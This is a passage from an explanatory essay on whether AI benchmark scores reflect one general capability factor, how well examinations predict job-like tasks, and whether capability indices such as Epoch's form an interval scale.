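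Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. Release date explained about half of the variance between models on the dominant factor ($R^2 = 0.505$). Zhu grouped 409 configurations by similarity and found a weaker group with a median release date of September 2025 and a stronger one with a median of March 2026.

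| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the strongest factor | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Not adjusted |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 62% | 49% (size) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% (date) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 75% of shared variation | 60% of shared variation (date) |

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It interprets this as evidence that the benchmarks largely measure the same thing.

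A factor remains after every adjustment in the table, so size and date don't fully explain it, and how much they do explain is uncertain. Zhu found a drop of 14.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. Zhu had set a 15-point drop as the passing threshold in advance, and so reports a narrow failure. But Zhu acknowledges that this threshold came from misreading Kearns's fall from 72% to 41% as an effect of size. With one row for each distinct model, the drop was 24 points. Removing the date trend also removes real progress, since later models are better partly because their makers learned how to build better ones.

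The dominant factor's share depends heavily on how the researcher prepares the scores. Stretching the scores lowered the share in the Kearns data but raised it from 75% to 92% in Zhu's. Ranking the models instead of using their scores raised it to 95%. It is therefore safer to conclude that a strong general factor exists than to compare its exact strength between studies.

### Why the structural and predictive tests disagree

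If tests of paid work measure something that examinations miss, they should form a separate factor. Zhu checked this with parallel analysis, which compares the factors in the data with those from random tables of the same size and keeps only the ones stronger than chance would produce. The analysis kept one factor, both before and after the adjustment for date, so the tests of paid work did not form a separate factor.

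When Zhu forced the program to extract three factors, the paid-work benchmarks loaded on the same one. But Terminal-Bench Hard, a coding test, and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, also loaded on that factor, and more strongly than either customer service benchmark did. It would therefore be hard to call it a factor for paid work.

Zhu also ran a predictive test:

1. Set aside one economic benchmark.
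2. Summarise the other eleven, either as a plain average or as three factors.
3. Use four fifths of the models to learn how the summary relates to the missing benchmark.
4. Predict the missing scores of the remaining models, and repeat until every model has had a prediction.

The plain average explained 77% of the variation in the held-out economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero, and the gain was nearly the same when each distinct model had only one row. A single number therefore leaves out information that helps predict these scores.

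The two tests give different results because they use different thresholds. Parallel analysis would have kept another dimension only if it accounted for as much variation as 1.57 average benchmarks, and it accounted for 0.91. The predictive test requires only a dependable reduction in error, however small. Similarly, pupils' school marks rise together across subjects, so a single average predicts a physics mark fairly well. Separate averages for sciences and languages would probably predict it a little better, even if the split between them is too weak to count as a factor.

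Three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones, so the predictive result is not specific to paid work. When Zhu held out Terminal-Bench v2.1, the eleven benchmarks used to predict it still included the closely related Terminal-Bench Hard. Zhu did not hold out all four economic benchmarks at once, which would show whether examinations alone can predict them.

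The result reverses with tree-based prediction methods. The figures above come from ridge regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, and another linear method gave nearly the same gain. Tree-based methods split the models into groups by their inputs and predict the average of each group. With these methods, three factors predicted less accurately than the plain average did on all four economic benchmarks, and the loss was about five times as large as the linear gain. With only 96 models, the groups are small, and three inputs give more ways than one to split the models on chance patterns.

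The tree methods also predicted worse overall, which is a fair reason to trust the linear methods more. But Zhu's plan did not specify a method in advance, so the choice came after seeing which fitted best. The evidence for more than one dimension is modest, and a larger table could change it.

### Commonsense benchmarks and the tasks they should predict

Zhu's tests use parts of one leaderboard to predict other parts of it. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 open models four well-known tests of common sense, such as choosing a plausible next event in an everyday scene. They then compared the results with those on eight other tasks that should require common sense, including recognising sarcasm, indirect requests, and what a speaker implies.

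The benchmarks consistently predicted performance on only two of the eight tasks, which involved following characters' mistaken beliefs and judging whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. On the task about implied meaning, models with better commonsense scores sometimes did worse. The 23 models' rankings shifted by an average of six places between a benchmark and a task, compared with about 7.7 places if the rankings were shuffled at random. For several of these tasks, choosing a model by its commonsense score was therefore not much better than choosing one at random.

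When Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for size, developer family and scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, no correlation remained statistically significant. This again looks like the general factor, with the commonsense tests mostly measuring which models are better overall. However, adjusting for that many variables with only 23 models leaves little statistical power, so the analysis could easily have missed a real link.

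A more practical test found some support for the benchmarks. The researchers learned the relationship from five developer families and used it to predict results for the models of the sixth. For the mistaken-beliefs task, predictions made without commonsense scores were worse than guessing the average for every model ($R^2$ of about −0.28). Adding those scores made the predictions reasonably good ($R^2$ of 0.48).

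Repairing the benchmarks did not make them better predictors. Researchers had already published cleaned or reworded versions of all four, and most ranked the models much as the originals did. The exception was a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, the pronoun test, whose correlation with the mistaken-beliefs task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original.

The study is limited to small models, mostly from before 2025. The outside tasks are multiple-choice sets of 31 to about 200 questions, so some of the weak links are probably noise. None of the tasks is a job, and predicting job performance from an exam is presumably harder than predicting performance on one language puzzle from another.

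### A perfect correlation with failure at the job

Suppose three models take an exam and then attempt a set of job tasks. The table shows two possible outcomes for the job tasks, with all scores in per cent.

| Model | Examination | Job tasks, outcome 1 | Job tasks, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | 82 |
| B | 60 | 6 | 86 |
| C | 80 | 10 | 90 |

In both outcomes, each extra 20 points on the examination goes with 4 more points on the job tasks, so the two scores correlate perfectly. The examination also ranks the models correctly, so an employer who has to pick one should pick C. But in outcome 1, C fails nine tasks in ten and shouldn't be used for the job, while in outcome 2 it might be worth using. The examination scores are the same in both outcomes, so they can't show which one is true.

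Factor analysis discards this information at the start, when it rescales the scores. Every column in the table becomes −1, 0 and 1, so the three are identical. The average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data would therefore be the same whether the models failed or completed nearly all of the economic tasks. A high correlation between examinations and work tests shows that models rank similarly on both, not that they can do the work.

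The remedy is to test some models on the job itself. If outcome 1 is the true one, the three results fix the line

$$\text{job} = 0.2 \times \text{examination} - 6,$$

and a fourth model with 70 on the examination should manage about 8% of the job tasks. Predictions outside the tested range are much riskier. The line gives 14% for a perfect examination score, but a real relationship might bend upwards or flatten long before that.

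### Whether capability has equal steps

Even if a capability were perfectly general, measuring how fast it grew would require an *interval scale*, on which equal steps represent equal amounts. Celsius is an example, since heating a litre of water from 10 to 20 degrees takes about as much energy as heating it from 20 to 30. A ranking is not an interval scale, because the gap between the best and second-best models could be large or tiny. Critics argue that capability scales use numbers as if they were interval scales but only show how models rank. Psychologists have had the same dispute about intelligence tests for decades.

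The argument starts from the curve that turns capability into a benchmark score. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Suppose someone relabels every capability $C$ as $C' = g(C)$, where $g$ is any function that always rises, and adjusts the curves to match:

$$s = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(g^{-1}(C') - D)\big)$$

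The predicted score $s$ is the same under either set of labels, so no benchmark result can favour one over the other. Three models at 130, 140 and 150 on the index are equally spaced. With the relabelling $C' = 2^{(C-130)/5}$, they become 1, 4 and 16, and the second step is four times the size of the first. Steady progress on the index is therefore exponential on the relabelled scale. Both kinds of scale are in common use, since METR's time horizon has doubled with roughly every five points on the index.

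The original labels are preferable only if we assume that all benchmarks share the same curve, and there is no strong reason to expect scores on school arithmetic and week-long software projects to rise along the same curve. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the data determine little beyond the order of the models.

Benchmark makers write new tests to separate the current best models, so the tests change as the models do. Reasoning models and harder tests of multi-step reasoning arrived at about the same time in 2024. If the new tests happened to measure exactly what the new models were good at, a general capability index would rise faster even if most other abilities were improving at their old rate.

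Epoch AI accepts part of this, describing the index as linear only "in theory" and saying that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to it. The best argument that the scale is more than a convention comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index. Its method uses no information about dates or computing power, yet the estimated capabilities rise in a straight line over time. There would be no particular reason to expect such a simple pattern if the scale were arbitrary.

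That is some evidence for the scale, but a straight line can also come from the way people build benchmarks. If they regularly release tests slightly too hard for the latest models, difficulty rises at a steady pace, and the capabilities estimated from those tests may too.

A more modest defence is to give the units a definite meaning. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, adapts Epoch AI's method and sets ten points equal to one unit of log-odds. If an agent passes a task half the time, ten more points would mean passing it about 73% of the time. Epoch AI similarly converts an index value back into the scores a model would be expected to get on each benchmark. In *FrontierCS 2*, equal steps on the index are equal steps in the log-odds of passing such tasks, but they may not be equal steps in research ability. The index also orders the agents almost exactly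 as their plain pass rates do.

Some claims about the speed of progress hold under any smooth relabelling of the capability scale. If the pace suddenly doubles on one scale, it also doubles at that moment on any other smooth scale, because the relabelling stretches progress just before and just after the change equally. A gradual speed-up can disappear, since a relabelling can turn a gentle curve into a straight line. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 averages over many months on each side, so its size depends on the scale. Whether there was a sharp break does not depend on the scale, but noisy data make a sharp break hard to distinguish from a gentle bend.

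A sudden change in the benchmarks can still look like a sudden change in the models. Researchers could check for this by recomputing the index for each model using only benchmarks that existed before its release, and again with differently shaped curves. An acceleration that appeared in every version would be much harder to dismiss. Epoch AI calls its method "just an early attempt" and says it needs better ways of detecting accelerations, among other improvements.
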